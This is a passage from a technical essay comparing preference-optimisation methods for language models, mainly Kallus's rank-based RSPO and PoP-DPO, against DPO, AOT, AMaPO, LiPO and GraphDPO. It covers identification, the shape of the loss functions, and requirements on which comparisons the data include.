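As Kallus explains, maximum score estimation, the accuracy-maximising method Charles Manski introduced in 1975, requires only that the noise in each comparison have a median of zero, not that the comparisons share a common link. The arithmetic and poetry example meets this requirement, and maximum score would identify the better response in both domains.

In return, the method identifies much less. Any two indices with the same signs fit such a model equally well, so rewards of 0, 1 and 3 are indistinguishable from 0, 1 and 1.01. Ranking the comparisons at least shows whether the second step is larger than the first. Manski could recover relative magnitudes because his index was a weighted sum of observed characteristics. Such an index changes sign along a straight boundary, whose tilt gives the ratios of the weights. A flexible index can have a bump on one side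 of the boundary that changes the sizes of the reward differences but not their signs. Kallus therefore doubts that sign information could identify the optimal policy for anything much more complex than a linear index.

Maximum score also learns slowly. Kallus cites Kim and Pollard's result that, for linear indices, its error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for the ranking estimator that Sherman analysed. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data with maximum score and 100 times as much with ranking. Kallus attributes the difference to the many thresholds that ranking uses, because averaging over them smooths out the sharp step that accuracy keeps at zero. Horowitz's smoothed version of maximum score falls between the two, with a rate of n^(−2/5) if the link has two well-behaved derivatives. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about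 316 times as much data.

A policy that gets only the signs right can still be useful. Kallus points out that it maximises a reward that ranks any two responses in the same order as the true one, though the policy may differ from the optimal one. If developers suspect that noise varies widely between domains, this weaker guarantee may be preferable to a precise answer that depends on a false common link.

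### When the policy class is too narrow

The identification argument assumes realizability, meaning that some policy in the class has the true index. Without it, each learner approaches its own best approximation, which for RSPO is a policy with the highest AUC in the class. Kallus warns that this policy need not be the closest to the optimal policy, because the objective measures fit to preferences rather than closeness. Several policies far apart might tie for the highest AUC, or the best-ranking policy might perform poorly once rescaled to the budget. He suggests that bounding the resulting error would require a further condition, under which AUC falls in proportion to a policy's distance from the true index.

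The one-parameter example from Gopalan and colleagues, with responses worth 2, 3 and 1, is a good test of ranking because it has no noise from finite data and its reference policy is uniform. Before normalisation, the parameter θ multiplies the first response's probability by e^θ and the second's by e^(−θ), so making the first response more likely makes the second, which is the best, less likely. When most of the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO makes the first more likely because it usually wins.

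RSPO does the same thing. Rescaling to the budget sets the size of θ, so ranking determines only its sign, and a positive θ ranks the dominant comparison correctly 73% of the time. With a KL budget of 0.2, the resulting policy produces the best response 12% of the time instead of 33%, and its average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. A negative θ would have raised the average to 2.35 at the same divergence. If the other two comparisons are equally frequent, θ gets the wrong sign under DPO once the first–third comparison makes up more than about 65% of the data. The threshold for RSPO is about 66%, so dropping the link assumption gives almost no protection here.

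Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with two-stage RLHF, in which the average reward cannot fall in this way. A separate reward model need not share the limits of the policy class, so it can represent all three rewards, and the second stage then searches for the best policy in the class. DPO and RSPO represent rewards only through the policy, so limits on the policy class also limit what they can learn from the labels.

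It is hard to say how often this matters for large models. A network with billions of parameters is far more flexible than a policy with one, but developers often train only part of it. In his language-model experiment, Kallus trained a rank-16 LoRA, a small set of weights added to an otherwise frozen network. Training only those weights may or may not allow the network to represent the optimal policy for a given reward and budget.

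### Which comparisons the data must include

Even with one link and a sufficiently rich policy class, RSPO can't learn about comparisons that the data never contain. Kallus's coverage condition requires that, for every pair of responses the reference policy could produce, the probability of drawing both from that policy is at most a fixed multiple of the pair's probability in the data. Drawing the two responses independently from the reference policy satisfies this condition. Responses from other sources, such as human writers or other models, may not satisfy it if they leave out something the reference policy often produces.

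Meeting the condition does not make the data efficient. When the reference policy produces A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time, only about 4% of the comparisons between different responses include C. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study how to choose comparisons more deliberately. They assume DPO with a correct logistic link and a fixed number n of labels. They show that the gap between the trained and optimal policies, measured by the KL-penalised reward, is governed up to constants by

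(1/n) · tr(I Σ⁺).

The matrix Σ describes how much information the chosen comparisons give about each direction in parameter space, and Σ⁺ is its inverse over the directions that comparisons can detect. The matrix I describes how strongly the policy changes when the parameters move in each direction. The trace, tr, adds up the remaining uncertainty, weighted by its effect on the policy. An upper bound of this form holds for DPO with enough data, and a lower bound of the same form holds on average for any method that learns from those comparisons.

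The ideal choice depends on the optimal policy, which nobody knows before collecting labels, so Han and colleagues use the reference policy in its place. For A, B and C, their formula assigns about 20% of the labels to comparisons that include C, a response the policy rarely produces. Sampling from the reference policy assigns them 4%, and choosing uniformly among the three possible comparisons assigns them 67%. Either alternative would need about 50% more labels to reach the same value of the criterion, because the first gives C too few labels and the second gives it too many.

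In their synthetic experiments, Han and colleagues found that a heuristic favouring high-probability responses performed poorly and improved little with more labels. They also tested their design on language models. With GPT-2-large and film reviews, using the design to select 175 of 1,000 prompts gave more reward for a given KL divergence than taking the first 175. With Pythia-2.8B and 160,800 dialogue comparisons, training on a half selected by the design gave better results than training on an arbitrary half, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

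These designs may not suit RSPO, because an unknown link changes which comparisons are needed. With a known link, comparing B with A and C with B is enough, because each win rate converts into a reward difference and adding the two gives the difference between C and A. This design satisfies the coverage condition of Han and colleagues. Theorem 3 also requires comparing C with A, since only that comparison tests whether the indices add up. On the ladder of 31 responses, DPO with the correct link could recover all the spacings from labels for neighbouring rungs alone. For RSPO, these comparisons would all be tied with one another, so every policy that ranked the rungs in the right order would have the highest AUC, whatever spacing it used.

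## PoP-DPO, the version that can be trained

Exact RSPO counts the pairs of comparisons for which s_i + s_j is positive, and a count has no slope for a gradient method to follow. PoP-DPO, short for pairs-of-pairs DPO, replaces each all-or-nothing term with a smooth penalty that shrinks as s_i + s_j grows. Kallus takes the penalty from DPO. On a batch of B comparisons, the two losses are

DPO: (1/B) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−s_i))

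PoP-DPO: (1/B²) Σ_i Σ_j log(1 + exp(−(s_i + s_j))).

Both have β = 1, because Kallus sets the temperature after training.

### One training step

A step of PoP-DPO differs from a step of DPO only in how it combines the margins:

1. Draw B comparisons and compute the log-probability of every response under the trained model and under the reference policy.
2. Subtract these to get the margins s_1 to s_B.
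3. Fill a B × B table with the sums s_i + s_j, apply log(1 + exp(−u)) to each entry u, and average the results.
4. Backpropagate from this average through the margins to the network's weights.

The forward and backward passes through the models take nearly all of the training time, and DPO needs the same passes. With B = 128, the table has 16,384 entries, which take very little time to compute compared with running a language model on 256 responses. The table adds no information about the annotators, since all its entries come from the same 128 labels.

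The diagonal of the table pairs each comparison with itself. A self-pair contributes log(1 + exp(−2s_i)), which is DPO's term with the margin doubled, so it doesn't rank one comparison against another. Self-pairs are a negligible share of the terms over a whole data set, but in a batch of B comparisons they are one term in B. Kallus uses batches of 128 in his synthetic experiments, where self-pairs are under 1% of the terms, and batches of 4 with a language model, where they are 4 of the 16 terms.

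In the language-model runs, he adds up the gradients from four such batches before each update, but forms pairs only within a batch. The 16 comparisons in one update could form 256 pairs, but he computes only 64, including 16 that pair a comparison with itself.

### How other comparisons affect the gradient

Changing s_i affects one row and one column of the table. Differentiating both gives the gradient of the PoP-DPO loss with respect to the network's weights θ:

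−(2/B) Σ_i w_i ∇s_i, where w_i = (1/B) Σ_j σ(−(s_i + s_j)).

The gradient of DPO has the same form without the factor of 2, and its weight is σ(−s_i). In PoP-DPO, each comparison still pushes the policy towards its own preferred response, and only the strength of the push changes, depending on the rest of the batch. For the batch with margins 2, 1 and −1.5, the weights are as follows.

| Margin | DPO weight | PoP-DPO weight |
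|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The comparison with margin 1 always has a weight of 0.27 under DPO. Under PoP-DPO, its weight falls to 0.04 if the other two margins are both 4, because all its sums are then well above zero. If the other two are both −1, its weight rises to 0.37, and raising its margin would help outweigh the two errors.

Training starts at the reference policy, where every margin is zero. Each σ is then ½, every comparison has the same weight, and PoP-DPO's gradient is twice DPO's. Kallus uses Adam-family optimisers, which largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient, so the first update is almost the same for both methods.

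PoP-DPO and DPO stay close while the margins are small. A Taylor expansion shows that the PoP-DPO loss equals twice the DPO loss plus s̄²/4, where s̄ is the average margin, apart from a constant and terms of fourth order in the margins. The s̄²/4 term discourages a large average margin. If the policy class lets the index be rescaled freely, minimising either quadratic approximation gives the same index up to a scale factor, and rescaling to the KL budget removes that factor. Any benefit of PoP-DPO over DPO must therefore come from larger margins, where the quadratic approximation fails.

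### Why an exponential loss would add nothing

Suppose the penalty were exp(−u) instead of log(1 + exp(−u)). The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

(1/B²) Σ_i Σ_j exp(−(s_i + s_j)) = [(1/B) Σ_i exp(−s_i)]².

The right-hand side is the square of an ordinary loss that treats each comparison separately. Since that loss is positive, squaring it does not change which policy minimises it. The B² terms would only rescale the gradient.

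A similar result holds for ranking in general. Gao and Zhou (2012) prove in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* that the pairwise exponential loss for AUC and the ordinary exponential loss for accuracy are equivalent. AdaBoost, which minimises the exponential loss for classification, and RankBoost, its counterpart for ranking, are therefore equivalent in the limit of infinite data. In ordinary ranking, the double sum factors into an average over items labelled good and an average over items labelled bad, and matching the two methods also requires choosing a threshold. For preference data, swapping the responses makes the two averages equal, so the identity is exact for any batch.

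The logistic loss does not factor in this way. It is nearly linear for badly misordered pairs, whereas the exponential loss keeps getting steeper. Both the pairing and the shape of the logistic penalty therefore make PoP-DPO differ from DPO.

### The logistic loss fits log-odds

The exact AUC depends only on the order of the indices, but the logistic loss also depends on their sizes, which brings back part of the assumption that RSPO removes.

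Take two comparisons whose probabilities of label 1 are p and p′, and suppose exactly one of them turns out to have label 1. The odds that it is the first are p(1 − p′) to p′(1 − p), an expression that also appears in Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*. Taking the logarithm gives

log[p/(1 − p)] − log[p′/(1 − p′)].

The expected logistic loss for these two comparisons is smallest when the difference between their scores equals this quantity. Scoring every comparison by its own log-odds achieves this for all pairs of comparisons. Adding a constant to every score would leave the differences unchanged, but swapping the two responses in a comparison must reverse the sign of its index, so the constant must be zero. In the three-response example, the log-odds are 2.76 for the C–B comparison and 0.24 for the B–A comparison. Their difference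 of 2.52 corresponds to the 92.5% chance that the C–B comparison is the one with label 1.

DPO's loss has the same minimiser. Its expected value for a single comparison is smallest when the index equals the log-odds of the label. If scores could take any value for any comparison, DPO and PoP-DPO would learn the same thing from unlimited data. Menon and Williamson (2016), in *Bipartite Ranking*, show more generally that four seemingly different objectives from ranking and probability estimation have the same minimisers.

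Under a logistic link, the log-odds are proportional to the reward difference and therefore to the true index, and the rescaling step requires only this proportionality. Under other links, including the distorted one, the relationship is nonlinear.

For some other losses, no single set of scores is best for every pair. Gao and Zhou's example is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), which is smallest for any two items when their scores differ by exactly 1. Three items with different probabilities cannot all be 1 apart on a line. Gao and Zhou prove that minimising the hinge loss can fail to maximise AUC even with unlimited data and unrestricted scores. It would therefore be a poor choice for this method, although an earlier version of Kallus's paper named it as an option alongside the logistic loss. According to Gao and Zhou, a pairwise loss leads to the highest AUC if it is convex, differentiable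 and never increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic loss meets these conditions.

The log-odds result applies when the batch is large or the loss omits self-pairs, the terms that pair a comparison with itself. With unlimited data, the self-pair terms alone would be minimized at half the log-odds, because they double the margin. In batches of 4, they pull the fitted scores below the log-odds by a fifth or more for close comparisons and by proportionally less for very lopsided ones, so the spacing is slightly wrong even if the link is logistic. Averaging only the other B(B − 1) terms would remove this error.

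### Where PoP-DPO and DPO differ

A policy cannot give every comparison an arbitrary score, because its indices must be additive, so that the index for A over C equals the index for A over B plus the index for B over C. The log-odds under the distorted link are not additive, so neither DPO nor PoP-DPO can fit every comparison exactly, and their approximations differ.

The table gives the fits to unlimited data in which the three comparisons are equally frequent.

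| Comparison | True reward difference | True log-odds | DPO | PoP-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 1 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| C against B | 2 | 2.76 | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| C against A | 3 | 6.69 | 3.64 | 3.71 |

The true ratio of the steps is 1 to 2. DPO fits a ratio of 1 to 9.8 and PoP-DPO fits 1 to 8.1, which is a small improvement. With the reference policy that almost never produces C and a KL budget of 0.2, DPO loses 15% of the achievable gain in reward and PoP-DPO loses 13%.

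The improvement comes from the weights. For a comparison with index t, the margin is t if the annotator agrees with the policy and −t otherwise. DPO's weights for these two outcomes, σ(−t) and σ(t), always add up to 1. At PoP-DPO's best fit, the weights add up to 0.41 for B against A, 0.65 for C against B and 0.72 for C against A. PoP-DPO therefore gives relatively more influence to comparisons that the policy separates widely. Both methods underestimate how often C beats A, predicting about 97.5% when the true rate is 99.9%, and the extra influence of this comparison in PoP-DPO pulls C and A slightly further apart. Since both fits already overestimate how often C beats B, the added distance goes between A and B.

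Kallus says the benefit of PoP-DPO is a wider range of contrasts. DPO contrasts only the responses within each comparison and relies on the link function to extrapolate, while PoP-DPO also contrasts comparisons with each other. The example supports his claim that this adds some robustness. But PoP-DPO still passes the extra contrasts through a logistic curve, and its fit is much closer to DPO's than to the true rewards.

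Even this difference disappears when the log-odds add up. If the data contain no comparisons of B with A, PoP-DPO can fit the two remaining log-odds exactly, so it learns the same wrong steps as DPO, 3.94 and 2.76. The two methods also give the same result in the arithmetic and poetry example, where each domain has its own logistic link.

### From a low loss to a good policy

A policy with a nearly minimal PoP-DPO loss must also have a nearly maximal AUC. Suppose that exactly one of two comparisons has label 1, and that it is the first with probability q. Ranking them in the wrong order lowers the AUC by |2q − 1|. It also makes the expected logistic loss at least log 2, the value for a tie. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of q, which is below log 2 by at least (2q − 1)²/2. Every misordered pair therefore raises the loss above its minimum by at least half the square of the reduction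 in AUC.

Let ε be the surrogate excess, meaning the policy's PoP-DPO loss minus the lowest loss that any scoring of the comparisons could reach. Averaging over pairs gives

shortfall in AUC ≤ √(2ε).

Kallus combines a bound of this order with his own result that, under his identification and smoothness assumptions, the shortfall in AUC is at least a constant times the squared error of the index. An excess of ε therefore allows a shortfall in AUC of order √ε and an index error of order ε^(1/4). This guarantee is weak, because halving the bound on the index error requires an excess 16 times smaller.

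The guarantee also gives no reason to prefer PoP-DPO to DPO. Agarwal bounds the shortfall in AUC using the excess of the ordinary logistic loss, which treats each item separately and, when applied to comparisons, is DPO's loss. For symmetric preference data, if two comparisons are in the wrong order, the errors in their fitted probabilities add up to at least the gap between their true probabilities. By the formula from Clémençon and colleagues, the shortfall in AUC is then at most four times the average error. The excess loss on a comparison is at least twice the square of the error in its fitted probability, so the shortfall is at most √(8ε), where ε is now DPO's excess loss. The constant is larger than for PoP-DPO, but the two excesses measure different losses, so the constants alone do not show which method ranks better.

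### Whether the excess can reach zero

Unless ε can approach zero, these bounds don't show that the policy approaches the right one. ε is the policy's excess over the best scoring of any kind, including scorings that no policy can produce. In the three-response example, the best policy for PoP-DPO still has an excess of about 0.013, which neither more data nor a larger network can reduce. For an excess of that size, the bounds guarantee only that the AUC is within 0.16 of the maximum, although this policy ranks all three comparisons correctly and has the highest possible AUC. A policy with a positive excess can therefore still rank well, but the theory can't prove that it does.

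More generally, the excess can be zero only if some policy has the log-odds as its index. Such a policy would have the highest possible AUC, because the log-odds are an increasing function of the true index. Kallus's Assumption 4, which makes the order of comparisons sufficient to identify the policy, requires any index with the highest AUC to be a multiple of the true one. The log-odds would then be a multiple of the true index, so the link would be logistic by definition.

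So if order identifies the right policy, the PoP-DPO excess can reach zero only under a logistic link, where DPO already has the correct model. If order does not identify the policy, the excess may reach zero under another link, but a perfect AUC no longer guarantees the right rewards. The data without comparisons of B with A are an example of the second case, since the excess is zero but the spacing is badly wrong.

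Kallus warns that his theorem for RSPO, which bounds the error of a policy that maximises the AUC itself, does not cover PoP-DPO. The true index always has the highest AUC, but the log-odds argument shows that it generally does not minimise the logistic ranking loss when the link isn't logistic. In his synthetic experiments, the reward from PoP-DPO falls as the link becomes more distorted, which he attributes to the logistic surrogate.

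Kallus also describes an objective closer to the exact AUC, which replaces the step function with a smooth curve F((s_i + s_j)/h), where F rises from 0 to 1 and the width h shrinks towards zero. Each pair then contributes at most 1 to the score, so this objective does not push the index towards the log-odds as the logistic loss does. However, it isn't convex in the index, so a gradient method can get stuck at a poor solution. A narrow curve is also almost flat for pairs that are far out of order, so the worst mistakes contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The logistic loss gives those pairs nearly full weight, which makes PoP-DPO easier to train.

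## Other methods that use several comparisons at once or drop the logistic link

PoP-DPO is one of several methods in which the effect of one comparison on the policy depends on other comparisons. It measures each margin within a single prompt, then adds the margins of two comparisons. Other methods match responses across prompts, adjust the target for each comparison, or rank longer lists of responses. Most of them keep the logistic link.

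### Sorting rewards across a batch

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) compares preferred and rejected responses as two groups. Its method, AOT (alignment via optimal transport), defines a response's reward as the log ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The goal is for the preferred group to have a higher reward than the rejected group at every percentile.

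At each training step, AOT sorts the log ratios of the preferred responses in the batch from lowest to highest and does the same for the rejected responses. It then subtracts each rejected value from the preferred value of the same rank. A convex loss, such as the logistic loss, penalises small and negative differences. Optimal transport is the problem of matching two distributions so that the total loss over the matched pairs is as small as possible. For single numbers and a convex loss, matching by rank solves it.

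Suppose the preferred responses in three comparisons have log ratios 3, 1 and 0.5, and the rejected responses have 1, 0 and 2. The margins are 2, 1 and −1.5. Sorting each set gives preferred values of 0.5, 1 and 3 and rejected values of 0, 1 and 2, so the differences are 0.5, 0 and 1. None is negative, so the preferred responses dominate even though the policy ranks the third pair incorrectly. With β = 1, DPO's average loss on this batch is 0.71 and AOT's logistic loss is 0.49. AOT's loss is lower because sorting matches the third rejected response's log ratio of 2 with the first preferred response's 3 instead of with 0.5.

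Matching across prompts brings back the Z(x) term, which cancels only between responses to the same prompt. A response's log ratio therefore also depends on how good the alternatives are. In the three-response example with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, B has a log ratio of −1.07 because C has most of the probability, so B counts as a low-reward response even when an annotator preferred it to A. PoP-DPO avoids this problem by subtracting within each prompt before comparing across prompts.

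The dominance condition needs no link function, but it doesn't determine the spacing of rewards. For any threshold, only comparisons with one response above it and one below it affect whether more preferred or rejected responses are above it. If the policy orders the responses correctly and the better response usually wins, the preferred response is the one above the threshold in most of these comparisons. With unlimited data, every policy with the right order therefore meets the condition, whether its reward steps are in the ratio 1 to 2 or 1 to 9.8. Melnyk and colleagues prove that the excess violation of dominance shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), but this doesn't bound the distance from the optimal policy.

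This version of AOT can use responses marked good or bad without a paired response to the same prompt. A second version requires ordinary comparisons. For each comparison, it computes the log ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected response's, once under the trained model and once under the reference policy. It then sorts the trained model's values and the reference policy's values separately, so the trained model's value for one comparison can be matched with the reference policy's value for another. PoP-DPO keeps each comparison's two values together because their difference is that comparison's margin.

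Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, a variant of Mistral 7B, on about 60,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback data set. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with reference answers, the version of their method that ignores which responses belong together scored 31.3%, and the version for ordinary comparisons scored 29.9%. DPO scored 27.4%, and the model scored 17.1% before this training. The methods were much closer on six other benchmarks, and no method led on all of them. Matching responses across prompts can evidently work in practice despite the missing Z(x), but the experiment did not vary the link function.

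They also found that AOT's AlpacaEval score rose with batch size, up to 35 samples on each of eight H100 GPUs, the most their set-up allowed in 2024. They expected this because a larger batch gives better estimates of the percentiles. A response's rank in a small batch can differ from its rank in the full data, so AOT's gradient is unbiased only in the limit of large batches. This reason for using larger batches does not apply to PoP-DPO. The sum of two margins does not depend on the rest of the batch, so PoP-DPO's gradient is unbiased even in a small batch if the loss omits self-pairs.

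### Targets set from the batch

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, use the batch to give more weight to comparisons that the policy gets wrong. Their method builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length. Let d be β times the resulting difference between the preferred and the rejected response. The loss is −log σ(d − γ), where γ is a target that d should exceed. (Deng and colleagues call γ a margin.)

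The target depends on the mean μ and the standard deviation S of d over the batch. When μ is positive, comparisons at or above the mean have a target of zero, and the others have

γ = β · exp(μ(μ − d)/S).

Suppose d is 2, 1 and −1.5 in a batch of three and β is 3, about the best value in their tests. The mean is 0.5, so the first two comparisons have a target of zero and the third has a target of about 6. The third comparison receives about 72% of the gradient weight, compared with 68% if every target were zero. PoP-DPO instead lowers the third comparison's share, to 61% for margins of 2, 1 and −1.5, because the other two partly offset its error.

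The formula's target also jumps from zero to β as d falls below the mean, so two nearly identical comparisons can get very different weights. Another oddity is that the comparisons above the mean get the positive targets instead when μ is negative.

On AlpacaEval 2, AMaPO's length-corrected score was 26.4% with Llama3-8B-Base, compared with 22.0% for SimPO and 18.2% for DPO. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, the scores were 46.1%, 44.7% and 40.3%. Deng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Every removal lowered the AlpacaEval score with the base model, but three of the four raised it with the instruction-tuned model, to as much as 48.6%. The benefit of the exact batch formula is therefore uncertain.

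These results don't bear on pairs-of-pairs ranking. AMaPO uses other comparisons only to calculate a mean and a standard deviation, and it keeps the logistic link. It optimises what Deng and colleagues call ranking accuracy, which is how often the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one and involves no ranking between comparisons.

### A noise scale for each prompt

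*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) drops the assumption, which PoP-DPO also makes, that the same link applies to every prompt. It keeps the logistic curve but gives each prompt its own noise scale q, so the preference probability for a reward difference of u is σ(u/q). For example, q would be ⅓ for arithmetic prompts with the link σ(3u) and 2 for poetry prompts with the link σ(u/2).

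Ordinary labels can't separate noise from the size of reward differences, so Khorasani and colleagues use data in which annotators also state how strongly they preferred a response. For a comparison with margin s and stated strength k, the main version of their loss is −log σ((βs − τk)/q), where τ converts strengths into units of reward.

Strength labels help only if they don't add up the way reward differences do. Suppose annotators preferred B to A, C to B and C to A, each with a strength of 1, and let τ = 1. The input to σ for each comparison is its reward difference minus 1, all divided by q. Adding the first two inputs and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q, which determines the scale. If the strength for C over A were 2, the result would be zero and q could have any value. Khorasani and colleagues prove more generally that the inputs determine q if and only if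 it is impossible to assign each response a number so that the differences between the numbers match all the strengths.

The theorem assumes that these inputs are known, but real data supply only directions and strengths. Most prompts in their training data also have only one pair of responses, which can't identify q. The practical method therefore shares information between prompts:

1. Split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot policies, each on four of the groups.
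2. Use each pilot to compute margins for the group it did not see.
3. Fit a small network that predicts q from the prompt, with values between ½ and 2.
4. Hold the network fixed and train the final policy.

Khorasani and colleagues warn that the fitted scale may reflect errors in the pilots as well as noise in the labels.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model as judge, a version that also divides each log ratio by the response's length won 65.3% of 800 matchups with DPO. The same method with q fixed at 1 won 56.6%. In a direct comparison, the learned scale beat the fixed one 57.7% of the time. Without length normalisation, learning the scale raised the win rate against DPO by only about one percentage point, although it added about five with a 1B model. These results, all from a single random seed, suggest that letting noise vary between prompts can help a logistic method, so the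 common link in PoP-DPO may be a limitation, but they do not show that the fitted scales are correct.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) considers annotation across prompts, in which people compare a response to one prompt with a response to another. PoP-DPO does not require such data, because it combines judgments about different prompts only in its loss.

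Direct comparisons across prompts could show which of two pairs differs more in reward, which PoP-DPO can't learn from ordinary labels. Suppose annotators usually prefer the better of two poems to the better of two arithmetic answers, and the worse arithmetic answer to the worse poem. The poems must then differ more in reward than the arithmetic answers do. This holds even if annotators are much noisier about poetry, as long as the response with the higher reward wins more than half the time. But annotators must be able to compare a poem with an arithmetic answer sensibly, and they might judge the prompts instead.

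DPO could not train on these labels directly, because the reward difference between responses to prompts x and x′ includes β log Z(x) − β log Z(x′), which cancels only when the two responses share a prompt. A developer would need a separate reward model or an estimate of both Z terms.

### Ranking several responses to one prompt

Listwise methods use more than two responses per prompt. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses per prompt from a 770-million-parameter model. They then used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to estimate each response's average win rate against the others. This rate, between 0 and 1, became the response's label ψ.

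Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, adds up DPO's logistic loss over all pairs of responses with different labels, with a weight for each pair of

|2^ψ_i − 2^ψ_j| · |1/log(1 + k_i) − 1/log(1 + k_j)|.

Here k_i is the position of response i when the current policy ranks the list. For the same difference in labels, a pair in first and second place has about 21 times the weight of a pair in seventh and eighth place. The weighting emphasises the top of the list and large differences in quality. Liu, Qin and colleagues report clear improvements over DPO on summarisation and dialogue tasks, and LiPO-λ kept improving as they lengthened the lists. Each term still applies the logistic curve to a difference in log ratios, so the method does not relax the link assumption.

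An automatic checker often can't rank eight responses, because several may be equally correct. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, handle this with a preference graph. Their method, GraphDPO, places responses with the same score in one layer and draws arrows from each layer to every worse one. For response i, the loss is

−log[exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + Σ_k exp(s_k))],

where the sum covers all the worse responses and, in this formula only, s_i is β times the log ratio of response i. With three correct and five incorrect answers, the loss has three terms, each contrasting one correct answer with all five incorrect ones. The correct answers are not compared with each other. With one correct and one incorrect answer, the loss is DPO's. With more responses, it follows the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the logistic link from two options to many.

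The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS). Each method received eight responses per prompt, although DPO used only the best and the worst. The GraphDPO scores in the table come from runs without a reference solution.

| Accuracy, % | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
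| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

Part of GraphDPO's improvement over DPO may come from other differences in training, such as its additional KL penalty, rather than from the graph. With only two responses per prompt, GraphDPO's ranking loss is the same as DPO's, yet it scored 88.8% on GSM8K, higher than the DPO baseline.

These results also provide little evidence about ranking with an unknown link. The labels come from answer checking and unit tests, so the better response always wins and there is no noise for a link to describe. A policy that orders every comparison correctly then has an AUC of 1 however the rewards are spaced, a case that Kallus's identification result excludes.

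Lists with noisy human labels would be more useful to RSPO. Eight responses to one prompt can form 28 comparisons and 56 groups of three, and each group provides a chain for testing whether reward differences add up. Annotators would have to judge the comparisons separately, because a single ranking would give the order of the responses but no direct evidence of which wins were nearly certain and which were close.

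The table sets out the differences between the methods. None of the papers on the methods other than PoP-DPO includes it among the baselines.

| Method | What one term of the loss compares | Data | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoP-DPO | Two comparisons, through the sum of their margins | Comparisons | Unknown but common to all prompts; the loss is logistic |
| AOT, unpaired | A preferred and a rejected response of equal rank in the batch | Responses marked good or bad | None in the dominance condition; the loss is usually logistic |
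| AOT, paired | Trained and reference log ratios of equal rank in the batch | Comparisons | As for unpaired AOT |
| AMaPO | Two responses, with a target set from the batch | Comparisons | Logistic |
| Uncertainty-normalised margins | Two responses, with a target set from the stated strength | Comparisons with strengths | Logistic, with a scale for each prompt |
| LiPO-λ | Two responses, weighted by their places in the list | Scored or ranked lists | Logistic |
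| GraphDPO | One response and all worse responses to the same prompt | Lists in graded layers | Plackett–Luce |

### Other answers to a wrong preference model

Kallus also proposes two learners that estimate the link or a substitute for it from the data. PSPO fits the link as an increasing step function inside the likelihood, and OSPO plugs in a regression estimate instead. His literature review describes two approaches from 2025 that neither estimate a link in this way nor rank comparisons.

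Zhang and Ying (2025) allow an unknown link in Markov decision processes, where a policy makes a series of decisions and annotators compare the resulting trajectories. Their method uses zeroth-order optimisation, which tests changes to a policy by their results instead of computing a gradient of the loss. It relies on the sign of the feedback from batches of comparisons. The sign is informative without a known link because, if the link is increasing and equals ½ at zero, the majority of labels on two trajectories shows which has the higher reward. The method needs new trajectories and labels as the policy changes, whereas RSPO can learn from a fixed data set.

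Xu and colleagues (2025) use a doubly robust method to protect against a wrong preference model. According to Kallus, the method gives the right answer with unlimited data if either of two components is correct: a full model of the probability that any response beats any other, or the reference policy. Doubly robust estimators generally start with a model's predictions and add a correction based on its errors, reweighted to match the responses the new policy would produce. If the preference model is correct, its errors average to zero, so the correction adds no bias. If the model is wrong but the response probabilities are known, the reweighted errors cancel its bias.

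A developer who samples all the training responses from the reference policy knows those probabilities, so this protection could cover a wrong link. However, the estimates become noisier when the new policy favours rare responses. In the earlier example, the reference policy produces C 1% of the time and the optimal policy produces it 8.5% of the time, so each sampled C would need a weight of 8.5. The method also replaces the common-link assumption with a different requirement, so its robustness is not evidence that ranking comparisons works.

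*DPO Unchained*, an ICML 2026 paper, generalizes the theory of human choice behind DPO. It shows that any loss that meets its conditions can be combined with any model of human choice, and that the loss need not be convex. The framework also covers common extensions of DPO, including margins and corrections for length. This gives developers a principled way to replace the Bradley–Terry model, but they still have to decide which choice model describes their annotators. The paper's only experiment is a toy example.

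The result on convexity is relevant to Horowitz's smoothed maximum score, which Kallus mentions as a possible way to train language models even though its objective is not convex. A theoretical justification for non-convex losses removes one objection to this method, but finding a good solution with gradient methods is still difficult. PoP-DPO does not need this justification because its logistic loss is convex in the index.

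## Whether real preference data depart from the logistic link

Training without a fixed link is worthwhile only if annotators' choices depart from the logistic curve enough to matter. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes two ways the standard model can fail. The preference probability may be a non-logistic function of the reward difference, or it may not be a function of any reward difference. Ranking comparisons helps only with the first failure, which most published measurements can't isolate.

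### Why calibration does not reveal the link

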